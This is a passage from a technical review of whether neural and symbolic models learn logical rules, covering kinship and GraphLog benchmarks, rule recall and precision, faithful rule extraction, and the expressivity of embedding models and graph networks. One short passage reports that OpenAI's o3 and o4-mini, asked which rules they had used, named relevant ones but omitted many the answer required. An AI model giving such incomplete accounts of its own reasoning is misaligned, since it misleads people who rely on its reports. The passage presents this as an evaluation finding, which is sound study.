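| Edge Transformer (single-edge) | .885 | .741 | .703 | .245 | .060 |
| NBFNet | .576 | .531 | .460 | .153 | .009 |
| EpiGNN (multiplication) | .520 | .604 | .491 | .156 | .009 |
| R-GCN | .347 | .672 | .283 | .051 | .032 |

The single-edge Edge Transformer keeps only one stated relation per pair of entities. The multi-edge version averages the vectors of all of them.

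The multi-edge version's score drops from .900 to .037 when the number of off-path facts rises. Its training set included questions with one or two such facts, but it did not learn to make longer detours. Many of its answers were still partly right. Its weighted F1, which gives credit for each correct relation, was .504 on the same questions. Das and colleagues note that a model may get "aunt" from the path and miss "maternal aunt", which counts as a failure under exact match.

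The R-GCN's .032 is harder to interpret because the model scored only .347 on questions like those in training, so the detours alone can't explain its low score on them. Das and colleagues attribute the weakness of all the graph networks to their close fit with path reasoning. That is plausible for NBFNet and EpiGNN, which compute each entity's relation to one fixed entity, but less convincing for the R-GCN, which has a separate vector for each person and could in principle use Lee's to record that he is a man.

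The training objective also made a large difference. NBFNet scored zero on every test set when trained with a margin loss, which suits questions with a single right relation. It scored .576 on training-level questions when trained with a loss that treats each relation as a separate yes-or-no decision.

The table contains no rule learners. Das and colleagues left out R5 and NCRL because these models can only follow paths, and CTP because it was too slow for so many rules and can't handle constraints. NoRA therefore shows that the format of these learners is limited, but it doesn't measure how well any rule learner performs. A learner in the style of FOIL, which is not limited to path rules, could at least represent the rule about Kim, Lee and Wes. Whether it could find 284 rules in random stories is unknown.

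### Easier questions than the measures suggest

High scores on the other test sets are also weaker evidence than they seem. The single-edge Edge Transformer did almost as well at depth 12 as at depth 7, but this is limited evidence that it generalises to longer reasoning. Randomly generated stories rarely produce questions that are hard in several ways at once, so deep questions tend to have few off-path facts. When Das and colleagues held backtrack load and width fixed, the multi-edge model's accuracy fell from above .8 at depth 4 to between about .2 and .6 at depth 6.

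The scores for ambiguous stories have a similar explanation. In one story, Rob's colleague is either Sean or Shah. Shah is underage and can't have a colleague, so it must be Sean. Rob lives where his colleague does, so a model has to exclude Shah to work out where Rob lives. But it can work out that Rob is Daisy's brother without considering the colleagues, although that question has the same reasoning width. Only 390 of the 6,452 questions in the wide test set required the model to rule out a reading. The Edge Transformer got 51% of these right, compared with 81% of the rest. Its overall score of .790 therefore mostly reflects questions in which the ambiguity makes no difference.

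Das and colleagues then made a second version, NoRA v1.1, to rule out the possibility that the hard questions required something the training data didn't cover. They built each test story by joining training stories. For example, one training story states that somebody is Joe's maternal grandmother, and another contains facts from which the same relationship follows. Replacing the statement with those facts gives a new story with four off-path facts instead of two. A model that could solve both parts and combine them would solve the new story. The models still failed on the off-path questions.

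Das and colleagues also tested two language models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, on stories without ambiguity. The prompt included all the world rules and two worked examples, so the models only had to apply the rules. With no off-path facts, o3 was almost perfect. With three off-path facts and a depth of seven, it got every question wrong. Overall, o4-mini did slightly worse than o3. When asked which rules they had used, the models named mostly relevant ones but left out many that the answer required, especially when the answer depended on off-path facts.

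However, o3 did slightly better on some deeper questions because it inferred in one step that a sibling's sibling is a sibling. NoRA has no rule for this, so proving it takes at least four steps through the parents. Every question deeper than nine steps that o3 answered correctly involved this inference. The shortcut is valid, but it means that a question ten steps deep under NoRA's rules may be much shallower for a model that already knows about families. OpenAI released o3 in 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so its failures don't show what current language models can do with the same rules.

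### What the designer supplied and what the model learned

R5 scored .98 on CLUTRR's longest chains. It learned its table of kinship rules from the data, but its designers built in the assumptions that one chain contains all the evidence and that two relations always combine into one. Both assumptions are true of CLUTRR's generator. The score is therefore good evidence that R5 can learn the entries of a composition table, but not that it can learn which facts matter. A vector model can also gain when its built-in assumptions match the benchmark, as EpiGNN did on STaR.

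A poor score is just as easy to misread. Nothing R5's table could contain would have solved STaR, so its failure there does not show that its search for rules is bad.

When training data are limited, built-in assumptions can legitimately provide information that the data do not contain. EpiGNN has weaker assumptions than the rule learners, and it falls behind the best of them on CLUTRR when it trains only on chains of two and three hops. However, whether an assumption is appropriate depends on the domain, and a benchmark can't test that if its generator is built on the same assumption.

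Das and colleagues also created a second world, HetioNet, with 55 rules about drugs, genes and diseases. In HetioNet, a drug can treat a disease only if it relieves the disease and has no side effects, so the side effects are an off-path fact. The version of EpiGNN that uses the minimum scored .005 on NoRA's off-path questions but .772 on HetioNet's, where the Edge Transformer scored .495. Das and colleagues suggest that the minimum suits this world. That makes sense for a rule that requires two conditions, because a minimum is high only if both inputs are. On HetioNet's deeper questions, the Edge Transformer did better, scoring .907 to EpiGNN's .351.

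## Does recovering the right rules show that the structure was learned?

R5's score on CLUTRR is only indirect evidence about its table of rules. A more direct check is to compare the table with the rules that generated the data. Lu and colleagues did this on GraphLog, whose true rules are all known.

### Twenty known rules per world

Sinha and colleagues built GraphLog from 20 relations with meaningless names such as r_3 and r_13. Each rule combines two relations into a third, as the uncle rule does. Their program accepts a random rule only if no earlier rule has the same body and the head does not occur in the body. This left 76 rules. The program shuffles them and makes each run of 20 consecutive rules a *world*, so the first world has rules 1 to 20, the second has rules 2 to 21, and there are 57 in all. Neighbouring worlds share 19 rules, and distant ones share none.

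The program builds one large graph for each world by repeatedly picking a fact and adding two new facts from which a rule derives it. To make a question, it takes two directly linked entities, hides the link and supplies another path between them, two to ten hops long. It then adds some neighbouring facts as distractions. Each world has 5,000 training graphs and 1,000 test graphs, and no test path has the same sequence of relations as a training path.

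*Rule recall* is the share of the 20 true rules that a learner's list contains, so each missing rule lowers the score by .05. E-GAT and R-GCN don't produce a list of rules, so they have no such score. Giving a trained network each of the 20 rule bodies as a small graph and counting the correct heads would test its answers on those 20 inputs, but not what it does with the same facts inside a larger graph.

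In the single-world tests of Sinha and colleagues, E-GAT averaged .61 over the 57 worlds and R-GCN averaged .54. Both models store one learned vector per relation. E-GAT's scores ranged from .27 to .91, although every world has 20 rules. It scored .27 in World 17, where paths average 3.2 hops, and .85 in World 20, where they average 8.6. A model that applied the rules should find short paths easier. The main difference between the two worlds seems to be variety, since World 17 has only 147 distinct sequences of relations and World 20 has 2,024. With 5,000 training graphs drawn from fewer than 147 sequences, a network can fit the training data by memorising sequences, which doesn't help with new ones.

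### R5's table and the true rules

Lu and colleagues compared R5 and CTP with these networks in ten worlds. In each world, they used the best of three versions of each network, which if anything favours the networks. The table gives accuracy for five of the worlds, with rule recall in brackets.

| World | Average hops | E-GAT | R-GCN | CTP | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | .412 | .347 | .685 (.80) | .755 (1.0) |
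| 17 | 3.2 | .347 | .181 | .789 (.85) | .947 (1.0) |
| 6 | 5.1 | .536 | .498 | .533 (.85) | .687 (.90) |
| 8 | 5.4 | .643 | .569 | .545 (.70) | .671 (.95) |
| 32 | 4.7 | .700 | .621 | .581 (.95) | .841 (1.0) |

R5 had the highest accuracy in all ten worlds and never had lower recall than CTP. Both rule learners are far ahead of the networks in World 2, but in World 8 E-GAT is ten points ahead of CTP and close to R5. CTP's accuracy is hard to predict from the number of rules it found. In World 32 it found 19 of the 20 rules but answered fewer questions correctly than R-GCN, and in World 17 it found only 17 rules and scored .789.

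High recall is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because GraphLog's training data include two-hop questions that each show a rule. If the path is r_3, r_13 and the answer is r_2, the learner only has to record that as a rule. The hard part is dealing with the training examples that contradict the rules, which Lu and colleagues call "bad cases".

The Re 2 dataset, generated with GraphLog's program, tests whether R5 can infer rules that never appear in isolation in its training data. The training paths are three to five hops long. R5's recall on Re 2 was .70, and CTP's was .30. R5's result on Re 2 is better evidence that it can discover rules than its perfect recall in World 2.

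### Full recall and wrong answers

Lu and colleagues then removed R5's policy value network, which learns which pair of relations to replace next, and left the choice to the tree search alone. In World 2, recall stayed at 1.0 but accuracy fell from .755 to .502. In World 6, R5 recovered 18 of the 20 rules with or without the network, but accuracy fell from .687 to .407, below the .498 of R-GCN, which has no readable rules. Recall probably did not drop because a two-hop path contains only one pair, so R5 can collect rules from such paths without choosing.

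The complete R5 can also recover every rule and still do poorly. Re 1, another generated dataset, has paths of up to 15 hops and only 1,000 training graphs. R5's rule recall there was 1.0, but its accuracy was .575. CTP had a recall of .75 and an accuracy of .190. In one run, R5 got 59% of the questions right, found no answer for 26%, and gave a wrong relation for the remaining 15% or so.

Both kinds of failure can come from the order in which R5 applies its rules. If R5 chooses the wrong pair, it can get stuck, as on CLUTRR, and here only 20 of the 400 ordered pairs have a rule.

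Order can even change the answer. Lu and colleagues print a few of R5's derivations, and one world's true rules include these four:

- r_15, r_8 → r_19
- r_19, r_4 → r_17
- r_8, r_4 → r_10
- r_15, r_10 → r_18

The path r_15, r_8, r_4 therefore reduces to r_17 from the left and to r_18 from the right, whereas both orders gave *great-uncle* for the path from Carl to Dora. Sinha and colleagues ruled out two rules with the same body to keep each world consistent, but the order of reduction can still change the result. Both r_17 and r_18 follow from the rules, but GraphLog accepts only one relation per question, so even a solver with exactly the right 20 rules would sometimes have to guess.

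Some of GraphLog's official answers do not follow from its rules. In the two errors that Lu and colleagues examine, R5 used only true rules, and no true rule could have produced the expected relation. A likely cause is that GraphLog's question generator collects every path between two linked entities up to a length limit, including paths that played no part in creating the link. Lu and colleagues report that worlds with longer paths contain more bad cases. A perfect reasoner would therefore score below 1.0 on GraphLog, and a network could gain accuracy that no true rule provides by learning statistical tendencies in the bad cases.

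R-GCN can correctly answer some questions that R5 leaves unanswered. When Lu and colleagues used R-GCN for those questions, accuracy on Re 2 rose from .440 to .652, so R-GCN was right on about half of them. On Re 1 it was right on only about a fifth. These figures don't show whether R-GCN was combining relations correctly or exploiting tendencies in the data.

### False rules

Recall ignores rules that should not be in the list. The measure that counts them is *precision*:

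recall = true rules found / all true rules

precision = true rules found / all rules learned

A learner that stored a result for all 400 pairs, including the 20 true rules, would have a recall of 1.0 and a precision of .05. Lu and colleagues report recall for R5 and CTP but not precision. R5's table contained at least one false rule, which turns r_8, r_18 into r_5. That rule would have produced the official answer to one of the two bad cases above, so R5 may have learned it from similar bad cases in training.

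The number of false rules is hard to guess from accuracy. The version of Mohsenvand's layer with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of about .5 still had an accuracy of about 98%. For R5, one would also have to decide how to count placeholders. An entry that turns r_3, r_9 into an invented relation is not among the true rules, but it isn't false either, since it only names the pair.

Other papers use "precision" differently. In *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022), a rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying its body in which its head also holds, which is also called the rule's confidence. Every rule in a list could have high precision in this sense, even if many of them are not among the true rules.

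The 2019 paper that introduced DRUM comes closer. Human annotators read ranked lists of rules from DRUM and Neural-LP and marked the first rule in each list that they thought was wrong. The first error usually came later in DRUM's lists. For both *wife* and *son*, two of Neural-LP's top three rules were wrong. One of the wrong rules for *son* was that a person's brother is their son, which ranked high because it shares the relation *brother* with the best rule for *son*. This method works only for relations that people already understand, and it checks only the top of the list.

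*RuDaS* (Cornelio and Thost, 2019) measured both recall and precision, but of facts instead of rules. Its program generates random rules and facts, then deletes some of the facts and adds irrelevant ones. Cornelio and Thost ran four learners, including AMIE+ (a later version of AMIE) and NTP (the original neural theorem prover), on 120 of these small datasets. They then applied the learned rules to clean test facts and compared the conclusions with those of the true rules.

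| | FOIL | AMIE+ | Neural-LP | NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of true conclusions | .23 | .73 | .24 | .39 |
| Precision of conclusions | .60 | .30 | .17 | .10 |
| Accuracy over all possible facts | .99 | .85 | .98 | .92 |

AMIE+ has by far the highest recall, but seven in ten of its conclusions are false. FOIL derives fewer false facts but misses three quarters of the true ones. Accuracy is useless here because almost every possible fact is false, so a learner that derives very little is nearly always right. Neural-LP has an accuracy of .98, although five in six of its conclusions are false.

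Cornelio and Thost also propose a score that compares the rules themselves. For each true rule, it finds the most similar learned rule with the same head relation, then averages the similarities. Adding false rules to the learned rules cannot lower this average, a weakness it shares with recall.

### Printed rules and the model behind them

R5 answers by looking up entries in its table, so an error in the table can cause an error in an answer. Neural-LP and DRUM compute answers with weights, and a separate procedure extracts rules from those weights after training. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017), the paper that introduced Neural-LP, describes this extraction as a way to visualise the model. The procedure outputs only rules whose combined weight exceeds a threshold.

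*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) proves that the rules Neural-LP prints can predict facts the model does not and miss facts that it does. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for DRUM and shows the cause with a medical example.

Suppose a model gives a weight of 1 to each path of the form "had contact with, has the diagnosis" and predicts a diagnosis if the total score exceeds 1.5. If Alice has had contact with two flu patients, Bob and Dave, there are two such paths from her to flu, so the score is 2 and the model predicts that she has flu. If Bob is her only infected contact, the score is 1 and the model does not predict flu.

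The candidate rule is "anyone who has had contact with a flu patient has flu", with a weight of 1. If the threshold for printing is also 1.5, the procedure doesn't print the rule, and nothing in the list explains Alice's diagnosis. If the threshold is 0.9, the procedure prints the rule, which predicts flu for everyone with a single infected contact, but the model does not.

No other list of ordinary if-then rules would do better. Suppose some list derives Alice's flu from her contacts with Bob and Dave, without naming Dave. Two variables in an ordinary rule may stand for the same person, so the list would also derive her flu when Bob is the only patient. The model counts patients, which such rules cannot do because they can only check whether there is at least one.

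In practice, the printed rules often derive only a small share of the model's predictions. Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on twelve standard benchmarks and used the same threshold for printing rules as for making predictions, which guarantees that the rules derive nothing the model doesn't predict. On the benchmarks from Freebase and from NELL, a graph of facts collected from the web, the rules often derived less than 3% of the model's predictions. On those from WordNet, a graph of word meanings, they typically derived 5% to 30%. One reason is that a rule's weight in these models is a product of seven numbers, most of them below 0.5, and 0.5 to the seventh power is about 0.008. Few single rules therefore reach a threshold of 0.01, but many weak paths together can. Wang and colleagues found that DRUM's printed rules covered less than 7% of its predictions.

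In DRUM's test with human readers, the annotators judged printed lists of rules. A sensible list is weak evidence about a model when, as in these results, the list accounts for so few of the model's predictions.

### Repairs and their costs

One repair, by Tena Cucala and colleagues, replaces the sums in Neural-LP with maximums, so that a fact's score comes only from its best path. They proved that the printed rules then derive exactly the facts the model predicts, on any input. The modified model performed about as well as the original on the twelve benchmarks.

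Another repair leaves DRUM unchanged and extends the rule language. In the flu example, the printed rule becomes "x has disease y if x has had contact with z_1 and z_2, both have y, and z_1 and z_2 are different people." Wang and colleagues proved that rules of this kind can describe any DRUM model exactly. Extracting all of them is rarely practical because there are too many combinations to check. Wang and colleagues also wrote a faster version, which took less than three minutes on each benchmark and extracts only the rules needed to explain the predictions on one dataset. These rules can have many conditions and are hard to read.

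Wang and colleagues also tried MMDRUM, a variant of DRUM that uses maximums throughout and has an exact list of short path rules. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall over predicted facts, was 6 to 14 points lower than DRUM's on the four WordNet benchmarks, within two points of DRUM's on the Freebase benchmarks, and higher on a dataset of family relations (93.1 to 89.4). So on some data, part of DRUM's accuracy comes from adding up evidence in ways that a list of path rules can't express.

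An exact list can still contain wrong rules. One of MMDRUM's ten best rules for families is that x is the sister of y if x is the daughter of z and z is the mother of y. The rule doesn't require x and y to be different people. Since the list matches the model exactly, the model must predict that a woman is her own sister whenever the graph records her relationship with her mother in both directions. With the original DRUM, drawing this conclusion from the printed rule would also have required knowing the two thresholds.

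### When the rules are the model

AnyBURL applies its rules directly, as Morris and colleagues note, so it has no extraction step. Deleting one of its rules removes every prediction that depended on that rule alone, whereas deleting a rule from the list extracted from Neural-LP does not change the model.

But a rule that AnyBURL actually uses may still be an accident of the data. Cornelio and Thost discuss a published example, a learned rule that anyone who is the chief executive of a company is male. AnyBURL can form rules of this kind, and this one would have high confidence in many knowledge graphs. That confidence is computed from the same graph as the rule, so it measures how common the pattern is among the recorded executives, not whether it holds for others. In GraphLog, a reader could check the list of 20 rules and find this one missing. Freebase has no such list, so a reader has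 to judge the rule by what they already know about chief executives.

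## Can vectors encode logical rules in principle?

AnyBURL can express the rule that chief executives are male as easily as the uncle rule. An embedding-based model does not store explicit rules, so any regularity in its predictions must follow from its vectors and scoring formula. With some formulas, no choice of vectors can produce certain rules, so more training data would not help.

### What it means to capture a rule

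TransE and its successors output scores, whereas a rule is about what is true. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, bridge this gap by giving each relation a cut-off. The model accepts a statement if its score passes the cut-off. Each relation then corresponds to a *region*, the set of all pairs of vectors that the model accepts for it. The model *captures* the uncle rule if, for all vectors x, y and z,

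(x, y) in the region of *brother* and (y, z) in the region of *mother* implies (x, z) in the region of *uncle*.

This has to hold for every possible vector, not only for those of Carl, Ann and Bob, because other people may be added to the graph later. The definition of capturing resembles that of soundness, but it starts from the statements that the model classifies as true instead of the facts in the input.

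A model can store facts without capturing the rules that relate them. A model is *fully expressive* if, with enough coordinates, it can accept any given list of facts and reject any given list of false statements. ComplEx is fully expressive, but it can fit "Ann is Bob's mother" and "Ann is Bob's parent" separately without capturing the rule that mothers are parents.

### TransE in two dimensions

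In the earlier example, the shift is (1.2, 0) for *brother*, (0, −1.6) for *mother*, and their sum, (1.2, −1.6), for *uncle*. For simplicity, the example leaves out TransE's requirement that entity vectors have length 1.

If Bob also has a sister, Eve, the fact brother(Bob, Eve) puts her at (1.8, −0.8), since Bob is at (0.6, −0.8). Ann, at (0.6, 0.8), is the mother of Eve's brother and therefore Eve's mother. But the shift from Ann to Eve is (0, −1.6) + (1.2, 0) = (1.2, −1.6), the vector for *uncle*. TransE gives uncle(Ann, Eve) a distance of 0, the best possible, and mother(Ann, Eve) a distance of 1.2. Addition ignores order, so a mother's brother and a brother's mother get the same vector.

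Further training cannot fix this. Leaving half-siblings aside, a brother's mother is one's own mother, so the vectors must satisfy *mother* + *brother* = *mother*. *Brother* must therefore be the zero vector, and *uncle*, which is *mother* + *brother*, must equal *mother*.

Allowing some error does not help either. Write λ_r for the largest distance at which the model accepts relation r. If entities can lie anywhere in the plane, the errors of two steps can add up, and TransE captures the rule "r, then s, gives t" exactly when

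‖r + s − t‖ + λ_r + λ_s ≤ λ_t

Swapping r and s doesn't change the condition. For the rule about a brother's mother, r and t are both *mother*, and the condition reduces to ‖brother‖ + λ_brother ≤ 0. Both terms must be zero, so the model accepts one person as another's brother only if they have identical vectors. The condition for the uncle rule then puts the region of *mother* inside the region of *uncle*, so the model accepts every mother as an uncle.

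Symmetric relations cause a milder problem. If the model accepts both sibling(a, b) and sibling(b, a), the two errors a + s − b and b + s − a add up to 2s, so s can be no longer than the cut-off. When the cut-off is small, *sibling* means little more than "close together".

TransE can handle many other rules, but it has difficulty with chains. In a single coordinate, it represents a relation as a diagonal band (*Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings*, 2024). A model captures a rule when the region for the rule's body lies inside the region for its head. In *Less Is MuRE*, Charpenay and Schockaert (2025) prove that bands of adjustable width can capture any set of rules stating that one relation implies another, that two together imply a third, that a relation is symmetric, or that one is the reverse of another.

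### Products and regions

DistMult and ComplEx are *bilinear* models. Their scores have the form a · M_r b, where a and b are the entity vectors and M_r is a matrix for the relation. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert proved that such a model can capture "every mother is a parent" only if the matrix for *mother* is a multiple of the matrix for *parent*. The same holds for *father*, so all three relations use the same score with different cut-offs. Any pair that meets the stricter of the cut-offs for *mother* and *father* also meets the other, so the model has to accept every mother as a father or every father as a mother.

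Apart from the trivial case of a zero matrix, such a model also ranks all candidates for Bob's mother and Bob's father in the same order. So a DistMult or ComplEx model that ranks mothers and fathers well can't have captured both rules. It may still accept the right parents for everyone in its graph, because it can fit those facts one by one.

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert also have a positive result for models in which each relation can be any *convex* region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Such regions can represent any finite set of facts together with any rules in which each new condition shares at most one variable with the earlier ones, which includes all path rules. But the construction uses one coordinate per entity, and some cases need almost that many.

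Convexity also has a drawback. Suppose Ann and Max live in different towns. The region for "lives in the same town as" contains the pairs (Ann, Ann) and (Max, Max), and the region for "lives in a different town from" contains (Ann, Max) and (Max, Ann). Because the regions are convex, each must also contain the midpoint of its two pairs, and the two midpoints are the same point. That point pairs a person whose vector is halfway between Ann's and Max's with himself, so this person would live in a different town from himself.

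Practical models use simpler shapes. BoxE uses boxes, ExpressivE uses parallelograms, and a later model uses octagons. According to *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks* (Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert, 2024), BoxE cannot capture path rules, although it does well on standard benchmarks. Parallelograms and octagons can each capture a single path rule, but it is harder to capture a whole set of rules without also capturing unwanted ones. Octagons can always do this if every rule in the set, and every non-trivial path rule that follows from the set, is *regular*, meaning that no relation occurs in it twice.

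The uncle rule is regular, but "a mother's mother is a grandmother" and "a brother's mother is a mother" are not, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary kinship. This doesn't prove that octagons fail on kinship rules, although there are known sets of rules outside the guarantee that they cannot capture exactly.

### MuRE

MuRE, a model from 2019, adds a single step to TransE. Before shifting a vector, it stretches or shrinks each coordinate:

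f(a, r, b) = −‖s∘a + r − b‖² + c_a + c_b

In MuRE, each relation has a vector s of stretching factors and a shift r. The learned numbers c_a and c_b let the model give higher scores to entities that appear in many facts. MuRE works like TransE if every factor is 1, and is close to DistMult if the shift is zero.

When relations can stretch a coordinate as well as shift it, their order can matter. Suppose that, in one coordinate, *brother* adds 1 and *mother* doubles. Starting from 5, applying *brother* then *mother* gives 12, while applying *mother* then *brother* gives 11.

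Charpenay and Schockaert analysed a region-based version of MuRE, which needs three numbers per relation and coordinate, while octagons need eight. They proved that it has the same guarantee as octagons for sets of regular path rules, as long as all entity vectors stay within a bounded box.

The guarantee fails without the box, when entity vectors are unbounded. Suppose a hospital admits a patient's parents, spouse and parents-in-law as visitors. Any MuRE embedding that captures these three rules for all vectors also implies that the spouse of a patient's parent is admitted, and so every step-parent. This happens because an infinite band fits inside another only if both have the same slope. The rules for parents and spouses therefore force all three relations to share a slope λ, and the rule for parents-in-law, which chains the spouse and parent relations, requires λ² = λ. The slope must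 then be 0 or, as in TransE, 1. Charpenay and Schockaert show that in both cases the model also captures the reversed chain, from patient to parent to the parent's spouse. Inside a box, a band can fit inside another with a different slope.

However, MuRE can capture a transitive relation, such as *ancestor*, only approximately. It also has trouble combining symmetric relations with rules that chain relations together. If *sibling* and *spouse* are both symmetric and *sibling* is also transitive, a MuRE model that captures a rule for "a spouse's sibling" must apply it to "a sibling's spouse" too. This causes no errors in English, which uses *brother-in-law* or *sister-in-law* for both, but many languages have separate words for them.

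In the experiments, stretching helped greatly on Kinships, a dataset of 26 kinship relations from the Alyawarra people of Australia, where TransE had an MRR of .089 and MuRE .633. ComplEx reached .757, probably because the data contain many symmetric relations. Charpenay and Schockaert trained all models the same way on the larger benchmarks. A MuRE variant with reversed facts scored .469 on WN18RR, which comes from WordNet, and .307 on FB15k-237. The best model, a version of ExpressivE without adjustable widths, scored .486 and .318.

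A greater ability to capture rules didn't reliably lead to better scores. On FB15k-237, BoxE, which can't capture path rules, scored .288, while standard ExpressivE, which can, scored .279. On WN18RR, ExpressivE scored .464 and BoxE scored .417.

### Comparisons instead of shifts

All the region models above compare fixed pairs of coordinates. RESHUFFLE, the model of Pavlović and colleagues, instead requires that certain coordinates of the first entity be no larger than certain coordinates of the second. Four comparisons over three coordinates are enough for the two kinship rules that defeated TransE. Write x_1 for the first coordinate of X's vector, and so on:

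- mother(X, Y) requires x_2 ≤ y_3.
- brother(X, Y) requires x_1 ≤ y_2 and x_3 ≤ y_3.
- uncle(X, Y) requires x_1 ≤ y_3.

For "brother, mother", the comparisons x_1 ≤ y_2 and y_2 ≤ z_3 give x_1 ≤ z_3, which represents *uncle*. For "mother, brother", x_2 ≤ y_3 and y_3 ≤ z_3 give x_2 ≤ z_3, which represents *mother*. Neither path implies the other's conclusion.

Some sets of rules do not work this way. For example, two people belong to the same generation if their parents do. A path between them must then have as many steps up as steps down, and a fixed list of comparisons cannot check this for paths of every length. However, Pavlović and colleagues proved that RESHUFFLE can capture any set of path rules up to any fixed number of inference steps.

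RESHUFFLE computes its entity vectors by message passing. Each entity's coordinates start as random zeros and ones, and each fact raises the second entity's coordinates until the comparisons hold. A comparison between two unconnected people can hold by chance, with a probability of 3/4, so the model repeats each comparison on many independent random coordinates. With 20 copies, the probability that all of them hold by chance is about 0.3%.

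### What message passing can distinguish

A graph network computes its vectors from the graph, so it can implement a rule only if it can compute different vectors for graphs on which the rule gives different results. For example, suppose all entities in an R-GCN start with the same vector. In one graph, Alice has had contact only with Bob, who has flu. In another, she has had contact with Bob and Dave, who both have flu.

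R-GCN averages over neighbours with the same relation. Suppose Alice has one contact with flu in the first graph and two in the second, and each flu patient has the vector h. Alice receives W_contact h in the first graph and ½ W_contact h + ½ W_contact h, the same vector, in the second. The node for flu also averages over its one or two patients, so Alice's vectors are identical in both graphs at every layer. This R-GCN therefore can't learn that a diagnosis requires two infected contacts, but a network that adds up contributions without dividing can.

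Networks that aggregate by summing also have limits. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) cites a result by Barceló and colleagues that any rule a GNN captures can be expressed in a logic called ALCQ. Statements in ALCQ describe one entity at a time. They combine its labels with "and", "or" and "not", and can require it to have at least or at most n neighbours of a certain kind, where the kind can depend on those neighbours' own neighbours. An example is "someone married to a child of a person with no daughters", the clue to Kim's gender in the story about Ann and Todd.

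The uncle rule concerns two people, so describing each of them separately is not enough. Suppose the graph also contains a second family, in which Paul is Rita's brother and Rita is Tom's mother. If everyone starts with the same vector, Tom's surroundings look the same as Bob's, so an R-GCN gives both the same vector and must score uncle(Carl, Tom) as high as uncle(Carl, Bob). The original R-GCN can tell Bob and Tom apart only if it has stored vectors for them from training.

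NBFNet avoids this problem by starting from Carl. Its messages reach Bob but not Tom, so the two get different vectors. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* reports that Huang and colleagues (2023) analysed both kinds of network with a relational version of the *Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm*, which gives every node a colour and repeatedly refines it according to the colours of its neighbours. A message-passing network cannot separate nodes that still share a colour after this refinement. Huang and colleagues extended Barceló's result to networks that start from one entity and a given question, showing that the logical rules such networks express belong to a particular fragment of first-order logic. Starting from Carl therefore enlarges the set of rules a network can express but does not remove all limits.

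Averaging imposes a stricter limit when all the weights are at least zero. Morris and Horrocks considered a broad class of rules whose conclusions remain true when facts are added. If any such rule is sound for a network of this kind, much simpler rules that cover all its conclusions are sound too. For example, if "anyone who has had contact with a flu patient is at risk" is sound, so is "anyone who has had contact with anybody is at risk".

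The proof keeps adding healthy contacts to a person who has one infected contact. If Alice has one infected contact and a million healthy ones, the rule still requires the network to predict that she is at risk, although the infected contact hardly affects the average. As the number of healthy contacts grows, the network's output approaches its output for a person with only healthy contacts. Since the network accepts scores equal to its threshold, it must predict that this person is at risk too. Networks that accept only scores above the threshold need a different analysis.

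For link prediction, Morris and Horrocks use an encoding that gives pairs of entities their own nodes. The bodies of the simpler rules then contain only facts between the same two entities. This excludes the uncle rule, which goes through a third person.

Vectors can also represent regularities that rules cannot. One of these averaging networks labels a person exactly when at least half of their neighbours have the label, and no first-order formula can express this condition for graphs of every size.

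### Possible does not mean learned

If no setting of the vectors captures a rule, no training method can produce a model that captures it. Pavlović and colleagues therefore call the ability to capture rules a necessary condition for learning them. Such a limit is a poor predictor of accuracy on a particular graph, as BoxE's scores show.

The ability to capture a rule is much weaker evidence of what a model will learn. Charpenay and Schockaert generated random facts for two relations r and s, added every fact that followed from the single rule t(X, Z) ← r(X, Y) ∧ s(Y, Z), and held back half of the facts about t for testing. The remaining graph implied every test answer. TransE can capture this rule by setting t = r + s, but it ranked the right entity first for only 1.5% of the test questions and in the top ten for 66%. MuRE ranked the right entity first for 25%, and the best of the five models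 tested did so for 31%.

TransE can easily represent the rule, but the facts around it are harder to fit, likely in part because an entity in random data can have several partners under the same relation. TransE can fit these facts exactly only by giving all the partners the same vector.

A proof of capacity can also rely on vectors that could not be trained in practice. The proof for MuRE uses one coordinate for every way of assigning a number from 0 to n to each of n relations, or (n + 1)^n coordinates. For the 11 relations of WN18RR, that is about 743 billion coordinates, whereas the experiments used 100. Fewer coordinates may suffice, but Charpenay and Schockaert note that the construction also uses very small constants, which would make it hard to learn.

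Greater flexibility can make learning worse. Pavlović and colleagues tested a variant of RESHUFFLE in which the matrices that select the coordinates can contain arbitrary positive numbers. The variant can represent everything the original can, but its Hits@10 on the smallest Freebase test was .304, compared with .747 for the original. It also did much worse on 10 of the other 11 tests. Pavlović and colleagues attribute the worse results to overfitting.

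The training method also affects performance. In Charpenay and Schockaert's main experiments, which compared each true fact with 50 random false ones, ComplEx had an MRR of .199 on FB15k-237. An earlier study that compared each fact with all possible replacements, using roughly 100 times the computation, reported .35 for vectors of the same size. Both studies used the same scoring formula, so ComplEx could capture the same set of rules in each.

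## Does high accuracy show that a graph network follows a rule?

A trained graph network may not follow a rule that its design allows it to represent, and a high test score doesn't show that it does. The R-GCNs that Morris and colleagues trained had no sound rules, even where their accuracy was nearly perfect. How much this shows about R-GCNs depends on the details of the definition of soundness, the proof and the experiments.

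### New facts and old conclusions

Soundness means that the network N predicts every fact that the rule r derives, on any input:

T_r(D) ⊆ T_N(D) for every dataset D.

The networks in this case predict a fact when the output for it reaches a fixed threshold.

Rules can be monotonic too, and all rules whose bodies contain no "not" are:

if D ⊆ D′, then T_r(D) ⊆ T_r(D′).

The facts that satisfied the rule's body in D are still in D′, so new facts can add conclusions but never remove existing ones. A set of such rules is a program in *Datalog*, a standard language for rules over databases.

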